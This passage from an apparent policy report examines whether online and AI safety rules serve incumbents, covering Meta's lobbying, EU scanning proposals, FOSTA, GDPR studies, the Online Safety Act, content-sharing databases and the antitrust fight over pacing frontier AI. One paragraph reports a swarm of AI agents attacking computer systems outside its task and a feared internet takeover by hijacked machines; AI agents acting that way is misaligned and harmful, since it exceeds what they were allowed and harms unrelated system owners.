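Apple and Google bear most of the cost in Texas, so raising rivals' costs is a possible motive for Meta. Meta also has a simpler motive, since it may not have to build the checks that Apple performs or answer for them in court. Small developers have more work too, because even the maker of a calculator app has to choose an age rating and follow the app store's new procedures, but nobody seems to have asked for the law in order to burden them.

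Meta's success has been limited. Bloomberg found that at least eight states had put duties on social media platforms themselves since 2024. The US House passed a package of child safety bills 267 to 117 in June 2026, without the "duty of care" that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. It lets regulators or families argue that a company's design was negligent even if the company broke no specific rule.

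That same month, Reuters' *Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* (2026) reported that Meta had sought immunity from claims that its products harmed children, while it faced thousands of such lawsuits. Mion (2026), in *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children*, adds that the company wanted the immunity included in the Kids Online Safety Act, the Senate's main bill. This would have been an unusually direct form of weakening capture, because a law meant to protect children would have shielded Meta from their parents' lawsuits.

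Meta settled with state attorneys general in late August. Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) reports that people who had fought for stricter rules treated the settlement as a roadmap for what was possible. By October, Apple and Google were lobbying to take liability out of draft online safety bills (McConvey, 2026, *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills*). All three companies say they want to protect children, but each has tried to avoid being the one that pays if protection fails.

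### Thorn and the scanning of private messages

In the European dispute over child abuse material, one organization that wanted a law also sold the technology needed to obey it. That organization, Thorn, is an American nonprofit co-founded by the actors Ashton Kutcher and Demi Moore that works against the sexual exploitation of children. Its product, Safer, helps companies find abuse images by matching uploads against known images and using AI to recognize new ones.

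In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which national authorities could order a messaging service to search its users' private messages for abuse material and for adults grooming children. Thorn supported the plan. *Who Benefits?* (2023), an investigation by Giacomo Zandonini, Apostolis Fotiadis and Luděk Stavinoha for the news site Balkan Insight, published correspondence showing how closely Thorn had worked with the office of Ylva Johansson, the commissioner responsible. In 2025 the European Ombudsman criticized Europol, the EU's police agency, for how it had handled the conflict of interest when one of its officials left to work for Thorn.

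The cost would have varied a great deal between services. A service that can read its users' messages could install scanning software on its servers. A service with end-to-end encryption can't read them, so it would have to scan each message on the user's phone before encrypting it. Signal, a small nonprofit, considers this incompatible with private messaging and said it would leave the EU rather than comply. Meta's WhatsApp also opposed scanning encrypted messages, so the dispute did not simply divide large companies from small ones. The Commission also proposed a new EU centre to offer some detection tools for free, which would have helped small services and perhaps reduced Thorn's sales.

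Thorn has no shareholders, and the harm it describes is terrible and real. But it also sells a detector, which makes it something of both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms. This is a problem for legislators, because an organization that sells a detector is not the best judge of its errors. If a service carried a billion images a day and a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, somebody would have to look at a million innocent images every day.

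Thorn did not get compulsory scanning of encrypted services in either legislature's version of the law. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member states agreed on a version that dropped compulsory scanning altogether.

### What happened after FOSTA

FOSTA began to affect websites before it became law. Within days of the Senate vote in March 2018, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States, saying it could not risk the rest of its business. Pounced.org, a volunteer-run personals site for furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), also closed and blamed the bill. Its owners had no obvious connection with trafficking, but website operators risked prison under the law and had little idea how a court would interpret it.

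Facebook announced its own dating service a month after Congress passed FOSTA, but it could hardly have known in November 2017 that Craigslist would abandon the market. The timing is also poor evidence that the law helped Facebook, since dating apps such as Tinder stayed open.

The best official evidence is *Sex Trafficking* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Prosecutors had brought one case under FOSTA's new criminal provision by March 2021, nearly three years after it became law. One person had sought damages under the same provision, and a court had dismissed the case. From 2014 to 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms for commercial sex, mostly under racketeering and money laundering laws. Officials told the auditors that FOSTA was still new and that the other laws had worked well.

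This fits the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators often write a special law for a new technology when general laws against fraud, injury and other harms would be enough. But FOSTA could still have had an effect, because a website can close over a law that prosecutors hardly ever use, particularly when the maximum sentence is 25 years. FOSTA also changed what victims and states could do in court, as the White House explained when the president signed it, and the count of federal prosecutions leaves out their cases. Advocates for sex workers, who had predicted that the law would miss its target and chill speech, felt the audit vindicated them, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

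The audit found that the online market for commercial sex had fragmented, the opposite of what the capture argument predicts. After Backpage disappeared, many platforms competed fiercely and none became dominant nationally. Many others shut down, suspended their American operations or moved overseas, which made investigations harder. But the authorities had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law, and the auditors concluded that nobody could separate the effects of the two. The seizure alone would probably have broken up the market, because it removed the largest platform.

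### What the GDPR did to small companies

The GDPR, a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is the closest case in which economists have measured a law's effects on competition in some detail. It governs personal data, so its results don't transfer directly to rules on dangerous content or AI.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside technology vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites. These vendors place ads, count visitors or host videos, and many collect personal data. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

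Economists commonly measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Suppose four vendors serve 40, 30, 20 and 10 websites. Their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the measure is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Now suppose five websites drop the third vendor and five drop the fourth.

| Vendor | Websites before | Share before | Websites after | Share after |
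| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 40% | 40 | 44.4% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 30 | 33.3% |
| C | 20 | 20% | 15 | 16.7% |
| D | 10 | 10% | 5 | 5.6% |
| Concentration measure | | 3,000 | | 3,395 |

Concentration rises by 13%, even though the largest vendor gains no customers. So a result like Johnson and colleagues' can mean that large companies lost less than small ones without taking customers from them, which still matters for competition.

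In their data, the increase came mostly from vendors that used personal data, and from companies owned by Google and Facebook gaining relative share. One plausible reason is that the GDPR can make a website's owner legally responsible for what its vendors do with visitors' data. A cautious owner would then keep the vendors they consider essential, or whose lawyers they trust, and drop the others. Small companies can lose business this way without any regulator acting against them, so the harm is easy to overlook.

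Most of the change did not last. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about where they were before the law, so the 17% figure describes a few months rather than a permanent change. But the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely and where enforcement was most likely.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found a larger effect on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that the GDPR drove about a third of the available apps out of the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and when developers find it worthwhile to make them, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the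 long run.

I am more confident in the direction of this result than in its size. Developers sell worldwide through the same store, so no large group of apps was clearly unaffected by the GDPR, and the estimate depends a good deal on timing. Google also changed its rules for developers during those years. Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the benefits of privacy. Users may not be worse off when an app leaves because it can no longer sell their locations.

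Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, in *The Impact of the GDPR on Content Providers* (2020), compared European news and media websites with American ones and found no clear fall in how much new material the European sites published or how much people engaged with it on social media. Their study covers publishers rather than the vendors they use, so it doesn't contradict Johnson and colleagues. A law can seriously burden a small vendor while barely affecting its customers.

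Facebook's history with the GDPR is a good reason to consider a company's motives separately from a law's effects. Memos that the Observer published in March 2019 described the company's earlier lobbying against European data protection rules. Later that month, Zuckerberg praised the GDPR and recommended it to other countries. By then it was law and had improved Facebook's position relative to other vendors in one market, though only for a while. In 2023 the Irish regulator used the same law to fine Meta a record €1.2 billion.

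### Small forums under the Online Safety Act

The UK law has drawn the most visible complaints from small sites, because it has no general exemption for them. Even a hobby forum must produce a written risk assessment. The maximum fine is £18 million or a tenth of revenue, whichever is greater, so having little revenue does not protect a small site.

In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran a London cycling forum and hosted about 300 other small communities, announced that they would all close the following March, just before the first duties took effect. Kitchen ran them largely alone and did not want to take on the personal risk. The Hamster Forum also closed and pointed its members to Instagram. This is close to a small-scale example of the first claim, because Meta owns Instagram.

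Other sites blocked British users or considered it. Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, blocked them in July 2025, citing the cost and legal risk of compliance. It had more reason to worry than a hobby forum because some of its users made sexual images. The programmers' forum Lobsters planned a block but dropped the plan.

These cases show that the law frightened some volunteers, but not how many forums it closed. Small forums had been losing members to Reddit, Discord and Facebook for years, and an owner who is already tired may reasonably give a new law as the reason for stopping. A proper estimate would compare the closure rate of British forums with that of similar forums elsewhere. Ofcom has also said that it expects less from small, low-risk services, and it seems very unlikely to fine a cycling club £18 million. But volunteers have to rely on Ofcom's restraint, without the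 legal advice that a large company can pay for.

Exempting every small site could have left dangerous ones outside the law. One of Ofcom's first investigations concerned a suicide forum that news reports had linked to at least 50 deaths in Britain. A size threshold that exempted the cycling forum could have exempted that one too. Exempting small AI developers poses a similar problem if one of them can release a dangerous model, although the cost of training has so far made this less likely at the frontier.

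The law's higher tier is based on the number of British users and certain features, such as software that recommends posts, regardless of revenue. It can therefore include services that have many readers but too little money for a large compliance department. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, feared that the encyclopedia would fall into the same tier as Facebook and might have to verify volunteers' identities. It challenged the thresholds in court and lost in August 2025, though the judge did not give the government permission to apply them in a way that would seriously impede Wikipedia.

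### What the Digital Services Act exempts

The EU's Digital Services Act does more to adjust its duties to size. Its main tiers are cumulative, so a larger service must also meet the duties in the earlier rows.

| Kind of service | Main duties |
| --- | --- |
| Any service that hosts users' content | Act on reports of illegal content and give reasons for removals |
| Platform above the "small enterprise" limit | Handle appeals, take part in outside dispute settlement, give priority to reports from approved organizations |
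| Platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess wider risks each year, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, pay a supervisory fee |

A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. If it grows past the limit, it usually gets another year before the additional duties apply. The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population.

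It's hard to call this a scheme by the largest platforms to burden startups, since those platforms carry the most expensive duties and several have fought them. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando went to court to escape the top tier and lost in 2025. Meta and TikTok challenged the supervisory fee and won that September, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set how the fee was calculated. The American government has also objected to the Act, calling it a tool of censorship.

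Despite the tiers, mid-sized platforms could suffer. A platform with 60 employees has many of the same duties as one with 6,000, except those reserved for the largest platforms, and may compete with the largest directly. Even the smallest platforms must deal with reports of illegal content. The harm to these platforms is a prediction from the text of the law, not a measurement, and the Act's exemptions alone do not prove that small platforms have done well under it.

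### Platforms that sue to stop safety laws

Large platforms have mostly paid trade groups to fight the American state laws on children's safety. They should have welcomed these laws if they generally wanted safety laws as barriers to entry. NetChoice, whose members include Meta, opposes all age verification laws, no matter who has to do the checking, and had ten active lawsuits on the subject in July 2025.

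NetChoice, a trade group Meta belongs to, was challenging some of the laws that Meta preferred. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another group Meta belongs to, asked the Supreme Court to block the Texas app-store law as unconstitutional and overly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tech Group Urges High Court To Block Texas App Store Law*. Two people told Bloomberg that Meta had tried and failed to persuade the association to stop opposing such bills. A trade group's lawsuit is therefore weak evidence of what any one member wants.

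The companies also have legal arguments that don't depend on their profits. A student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, separately challenged the app-store law on First Amendment grounds, and the same judge agreed with both sets of challengers. Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling* reports that the full Fifth Circuit will reconsider a July 2026 decision that kept a block on part of another Texas law, which requires companies to filter content for minors.

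The lawsuits count against the claim that platforms usually seek strict rules to exclude competitors. They are more consistent with companies opposing most costly rules and, when they expect to lose, trying to shift the cost to others. Small companies may still be hurt most by the laws that survive, because a volunteer who runs a forum can't afford to lobby in even one state, let alone the 20 where Meta can.

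## When competitors coordinate in the name of safety

Companies can also agree on safety measures among themselves, without going through a legislature. Such an agreement may prevent harms that no company can stop alone, but it may also give rivals an excuse to stop competing, and voters get no say in it.

### Why rivals might need an agreement

Suppose two AI companies each have a new model that needs two more months of safety testing. The table shows what a company would earn, in billions of dollars, depending on what it and its rival do.

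| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company tests | 8 | 3 |
| Company releases now | 10 | 6 |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release now and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had tested. An agreement to test would solve the problem if each company could check that the other was keeping it.

A price-fixing ring has the same payoffs. If we replace "tests" with "keeps its price high", the table describes two companies that would both like to charge more but can't trust each other to do it. The companies gain from an agreement in either case, so we can't judge from their enthusiasm whether the public gains too.

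In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price fixing, without considering justifications. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

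Judges have good reason to be suspicious when competitors coordinate in the name of safety. In 1980 a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires, as an alternative to steel tubing. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. Many state and local governments copied the association's code into law, so the vote kept plastic tubing out of much of the market. A plastics manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1988.

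### How platforms share fingerprints

Social media companies have cooperated most closely on images and videos that nearly everyone wants removed. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a photograph into a numerical fingerprint that changes little if someone resizes or recompresses the photograph. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, gives platforms lists of these fingerprints so they can recognize known images without storing copies.

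Facebook released a similar tool, PDQ, in 2019. It gives each image a fingerprint of 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated images differ in about 128 places on average, and Facebook recommended treating images as a match if they differed in 31 or fewer. Raising that limit would catch more altered copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database for terrorist material in December 2016. They founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism the following year to run this and other joint work. The database works roughly like this:

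1. A member finds a terrorist video that breaks its own rules.
2. It computes a fingerprint and adds it to the database with a label, but keeps the video.
3. Other members compare new uploads with the fingerprint.
4. If one matches, each member decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

Speed matters most after an attack. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch shooter's video in the first 24 hours, and the Forum's members shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions. No company could have found all of those versions as quickly alone. The Forum later became an independent nonprofit with its own staff and has grown to more than 30 member companies.

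This kind of cooperation lowers small rivals' costs. A small video site can use fingerprints that would have taken it years to collect. The Forum doesn't fit weakening capture very well either. Its founders were under pressure from European governments and may have hoped to avoid regulation, but in 2021 the EU passed a law that requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

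### The argument about content cartels

The legal scholar evelyn douek, who writes her name in lower case, made the best-known criticism of these arrangements in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She applied the term to platforms that work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Her main worries were that

- one company's mistake would spread to all the others,
- users and researchers would not know which company to blame,
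- the largest companies would in effect write the rules for smaller ones, and
- cooperation would spread from child abuse images, which the law defines fairly clearly, to subjects on which people disagree, such as terrorism and foreign propaganda.

When platforms copy each other's removal decisions, a lawful video is more likely to be removed from all of them. Suppose each of three platforms wrongly removes 5% of the lawful videos in some difficult category. If their mistakes are independent, one in 8,000 of those videos will be removed by all three. If two platforms copy the third, it will be one in 20. Real platforms fall in between, because their reviewers make similar mistakes and a platform can choose to keep a video that another has flagged.

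A case at one company, Meta, suggests that such a mistake can persist even after many successful appeals. Meta put a cartoon about police violence in Colombia into its bank of prohibited images, and its software then removed the cartoon wherever users had posted it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, reported in 2022 that 215 users had appealed and 98% of them had won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case. If the cartoon had been in a shared database, the appeals would have been spread across several companies, and none would have seen the whole pattern.

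Outsiders also can't check the fingerprints properly, because a fingerprint does not reveal the image it came from. This matters for the claim that safety categories serve a political side. The Forum at first limited its database largely to groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which covered al-Qaeda and the Islamic State but hardly any far-right groups, so even consistent enforcement could be lopsided. It has since added other categories, such as attackers' manifestos.

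douek did not want platforms to stop cooperating. She thought some joint work was necessary and that companies should have to justify it and open it to scrutiny. Her argument is strongest where the definition is vague and weakest for child abuse images. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many lawful posts the terrorism database has removed, so we don't know how often the problem she described occurs.

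### Advertisers and the Federal Trade Commission

Advertisers set a different kind of common standard through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which the World Federation of Advertisers founded in 2019. The federation's members account for most of the world's advertising spending. The alliance listed categories of content that advertising should not support, such as terrorism and hate speech, and defined levels of risk for less extreme material. Platforms and advertising agencies could then use the same terms. The federation said that each member decided for itself where to advertise.

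In July 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the alliance of organizing boycotts of conservative speech. They published internal emails about Twitter and Joe Rogan's podcast on Spotify. The next month X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers. Within days the federation closed the alliance, saying it lacked the resources to continue.

The dispute is partly about whether the advertisers agreed on anything. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and cut its moderation staff, a company could worry about its ads appearing beside Nazi posts without coordinating with anyone. But a common standard, discussed by companies that control most of the advertising money, could make it easier for them to leave together. Any agreement made a difference if a company would have stayed without the alliance.

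The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, took up the issue under President Trump:

- In February 2025 it opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and asked people whom platforms had banned or demoted to describe what had happened. It took comments until May. Such an inquiry collects complaints and does not decide whether anyone broke the law.
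- In June it proposed an order as a condition of allowing the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The order, which became final in September, bars Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual clients can still choose where their ads appear.
- In May it demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had published a report on ads next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Media Matters sued. A federal judge blocked the demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech, and in October an appeals court left that decision in place while the Commission appealed.

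Critics object that advertisers have a right not to pay for speech they dislike, and that watchdogs have a right to criticize a platform to its advertisers. On this view, the Commission was itself jawboning when it used a merger review and a demand for documents to pressure private speech. The objection depends partly on why the advertisers acted, because the Supreme Court protected a politically motivated boycott of white merchants in 1982 but in 1990 declined to protect a boycott by lawyers who wanted higher fees.

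The Omnicom order is the easiest of these actions to defend, because each client can still choose where to advertise. But the reason for a boycott normally wouldn't matter under competition law. If agencies agree to withhold advertising from a publisher, they restrain trade just as much whether they object to its nudity or its politics. The order covers only politics, which makes it look more like a rule about speech than a rule about competition. The demand to Media Matters is harder to justify, because Media Matters was a critic and neither bought nor sold the advertising.

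### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

AI companies took up a more ambitious kind of coordination in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei had dismissed a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

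His plan had three parts:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Competition law is an obstacle mainly to the second part. Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

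Amodei's competitors answered his call to slow down within hours. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Amodei's commitment on evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right" (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

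Politics in Washington did not favour a waiver. In August, Sacks argued that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI" and would handicap the country against China (Fortune, 2026). He had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the previous October and had since left the White House. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

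Such an accord can't protect its signatories from competition law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of the plan and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could authorize an exception.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They say the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

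The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. His clients can consistently want safe AI and want someone other than the companies to decide how fast it develops. Their claim for damages is more awkward, because it treats a slowdown as a loss to subscribers.

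The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement existed, and they rely almost entirely on public statements. The complaint describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Companies can make an illegal agreement in public, but these statements are vague about the terms of any agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, Musk promised nothing, and Amodei explicitly treated limits on pace as something the companies still had to negotiate. Nobody named a speed, a date or a level of capability that a company would not exceed.

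Lehane's remark is better evidence because it describes actual work between rivals. But the companies might have spent those weeks exchanging information about attacks or comparing safety tests. The plaintiffs filed no internal documents that would settle this and would need to obtain some if the case goes forward.

They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is a poor argument, because accepting it would mean punishing a company for asking whether its plans were legal. Going ahead without the waiver is somewhat more incriminating, but Altman described starting "the work of providing this confidence" in AI safety, which need not include a limit on pace.

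If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement on pace, the companies would find it hard to defend. After the engineers' case, they could not simply reply that faster competition would be dangerous. They would have to argue that the agreement improved competition, perhaps because customers buy more AI when they trust it. An agreement about evaluators would be easier to defend because it takes little away from customers.

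The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. Suppose 10 million people each pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the product 5% less valuable to them for a year. Each loses $1 a month, or $120 million in all, and a court would triple that to $360 million. But to support the 5% figure, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the slowdown, which would be very hard. Still, the possible size of the damages helps explain why a company's lawyers might worry about a case the company would probably win.

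### Who gains from a slower pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down.

Amodei's essay gives this suspicion some support. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He probably meant that no company should lose customers for being careful, but cartels also keep their members from losing customers to one another.

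How much the leader gains from an agreement to slow down depends on which companies it slows. Suppose the best model scores 100 on a capability measure, its rival scores 70, and both improve by 10 points a month. The rival is three months behind. If the agreement halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 30 points, but the rival is now six months behind. If it halves only the leader's speed, the rival catches up in six months.

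Anthropic says it prefers a system that would slow work on the most capable models but not on those catching up. This would hurt Anthropic as long as it leads, so the preference is evidence against entry-barrier capture. The company also asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2023, when it was much smaller and had no lead to protect. Still, a few leading developers could all benefit if none had to spend as much to stay ahead. We can't judge an agreement on pace without knowing which models it would cover, how long it would last and who could end it.

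### Whether a waiver would help

People use "waiver" to mean several things. Congress could pass an exemption, which would also block private lawsuits like *Buist* over the conduct it covered. The FTC and the Justice Department could publish guidance on what they consider acceptable. A company could also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. Guidance and letters are quicker, but they do not bind private plaintiffs.

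An American waiver would not help in Europe. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, Constantin reports, so companies have to assess the legality of their own agreements. Since then, the EU has created only one soft safe harbour for standards among competitors, and it covers sustainability.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has argued that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from working together on safety. It suggested that the antitrust agencies could give companies clearer protection by promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A later Lawfare article called a coordinated pause the most acute form of the problem. It quoted a leading developer as saying it expected to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same, an offer that would have no effect if accepting it were illegal.

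In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". That seems too strong a charge against Amodei, who committed Anthropic to evaluators without waiting for an exemption. But his commitment and Altman's also showed that companies can do a good deal without one.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) polled a group of antitrust experts and found that most opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One mentioned a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that if officials could excuse a loss of competition for the sake of safety, they would soon excuse it for other political goals. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts, so the poll is only a rough guide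 to opinion in the field.

The FTC recently used a merger review to influence where political advertising money goes, and it could also use a waiver to reward companies it likes. A company that needed official permission to discuss safety would have a reason to avoid criticizing the government.

Legislation would avoid some of these difficulties. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included pacing in his November outline of a federal law. If Congress set the limits, each company could obey them without an agreement among rivals. Amodei also wrote that complying with such a law should not shield a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses that passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei was therefore asking to protect conversations about safety, not to protect companies from the consequences of an unsafe product.

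### Threat data, standards and pace

The word "coordination" covers activities that carry very different risks.

| | Sharing threat data | Agreeing on standards | Agreeing on pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What rivals exchange | Signs of an attack or a dangerous user | Tests, definitions and rules for evaluators | Limits on how fast models improve |
| What customers may lose | Access, if the data are wrong | Products that the standard shuts out | Better models, sooner |
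| Closest precedent | Fingerprint databases | The advertising alliance | The carmakers' smog agreement |

The experience of social media platforms is most useful as a guide to sharing threat data. An AI company that discovers a way around its safeguards could warn others, much as platforms share digital fingerprints of harmful content, without discussing prices or release dates. Congress provided a legal model in 2015, when it exempted companies from antitrust liability for exchanging information about cyber threats. But as douek warned, sharing can also spread one company's mistakes to the others. If a company wrongly marks a vaccine researcher as a potential bioterrorist and shares the label, every major developer might refuse to serve her.

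The record on standards is thinner and less encouraging. The advertising alliance had fairly ordinary definitions of harmful content, but people disagreed about how its members applied them, and the alliance did not survive the resulting political and legal attack. AI companies could at least test some of their standards against measurable results, for example by checking whether an evaluator finds faults deliberately planted in a model. The steel companies' success in 1980 suggests that who votes on a standard may matter as much as what the standard requires.

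Carmakers offer a closer comparison for a coordinated slowdown than social media platforms, which never agreed to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car manufacturers of having agreed, since 1953, not to compete in developing pollution controls. They had presented their arrangement as cooperation against smog, and they settled without admitting guilt. Amodei wants to slow capabilities so that safety can catch up, while the carmakers allegedly slowed the safety technology itself. But an outsider in 1955 would have had trouble telling whether the cooperation was delaying cleaner cars, since only the companies in the agreement knew how fast the work could go.

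## What statistical tests show about political bias in moderation

American conservatives have complained for years that social media companies suspend them more often than liberals. Twitter did suspend them more often, at least around the 2020 election. That difference alone does not show that Twitter treated them unfairly, because it could have several causes, and only some involve singling out users for their politics.

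### A fourfold gap without unequal treatment

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users from party A and 1,000 from party B. In one year, 200 of A's users (20%) and 50 of B's (5%) break the same rule. The platform's staff can't see anyone's politics, and they catch and suspend half of all violators. They suspend 100 users from A (10%) and 25 from B (2.5%). A's users are four times as likely to be suspended, even though the staff treated violators from both parties the same way.

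Now suppose 100 users in each party break the rule, but the staff suspend every violator from A and only a quarter of those from B. The suspension rates are again 10% and 2.5%, but this time the staff are favouring B.

A slanted rule is harder to notice. Suppose 50 users in party A and 50 in party B share claims that people on both sides recognize as false. Another 150 in A share a falsehood that suits A, and 150 more in B share an equally bad one that suits B. If the platform's definition of misinformation includes A's falsehood but not B's, its staff will count 200 violators in A and 50 in B. If they then suspend half of the violators in each party, anyone who checks their decisions against the written rule will find nothing wrong.

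| | Share falsehoods (A / B) | Break the written rule (A / B) | Violators suspended (A / B) | Accounts lost (A / B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different conduct | 200 / 50 | 200 / 50 | 50% / 50% | 100 / 25 |
| Unequal enforcement | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100% / 25% | 100 / 25 |
| Slanted rule | 200 / 200 | 200 / 50 | 50% / 50% | 100 / 25 |

A list of suspended accounts shows only whom the platform suspended. To detect unequal enforcement, a researcher also has to measure what users did. If the rule itself may be slanted, the researcher has to measure that behavior by a standard other than the platform's own.

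An early claim of bias came from the writer Richard Hanania, who compiled 22 prominent suspensions from Twitter and found that 21 of the accounts belonged to Trump supporters. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* points out that several of the 21 were neo-Nazis, and that one was the American Nazi Party.

### Nine thousand Twitter users

Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study that he and four colleagues published in *Nature*, which did measure conduct. They worked in four steps:

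1. From 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, they drew 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020.
2. They recorded which news sites each user had linked to in the month before the election.
3. Eight professional fact-checkers, and separately a panel of ordinary people, rated how trustworthy 60 of those sites were.
4. Nine months later, the team checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

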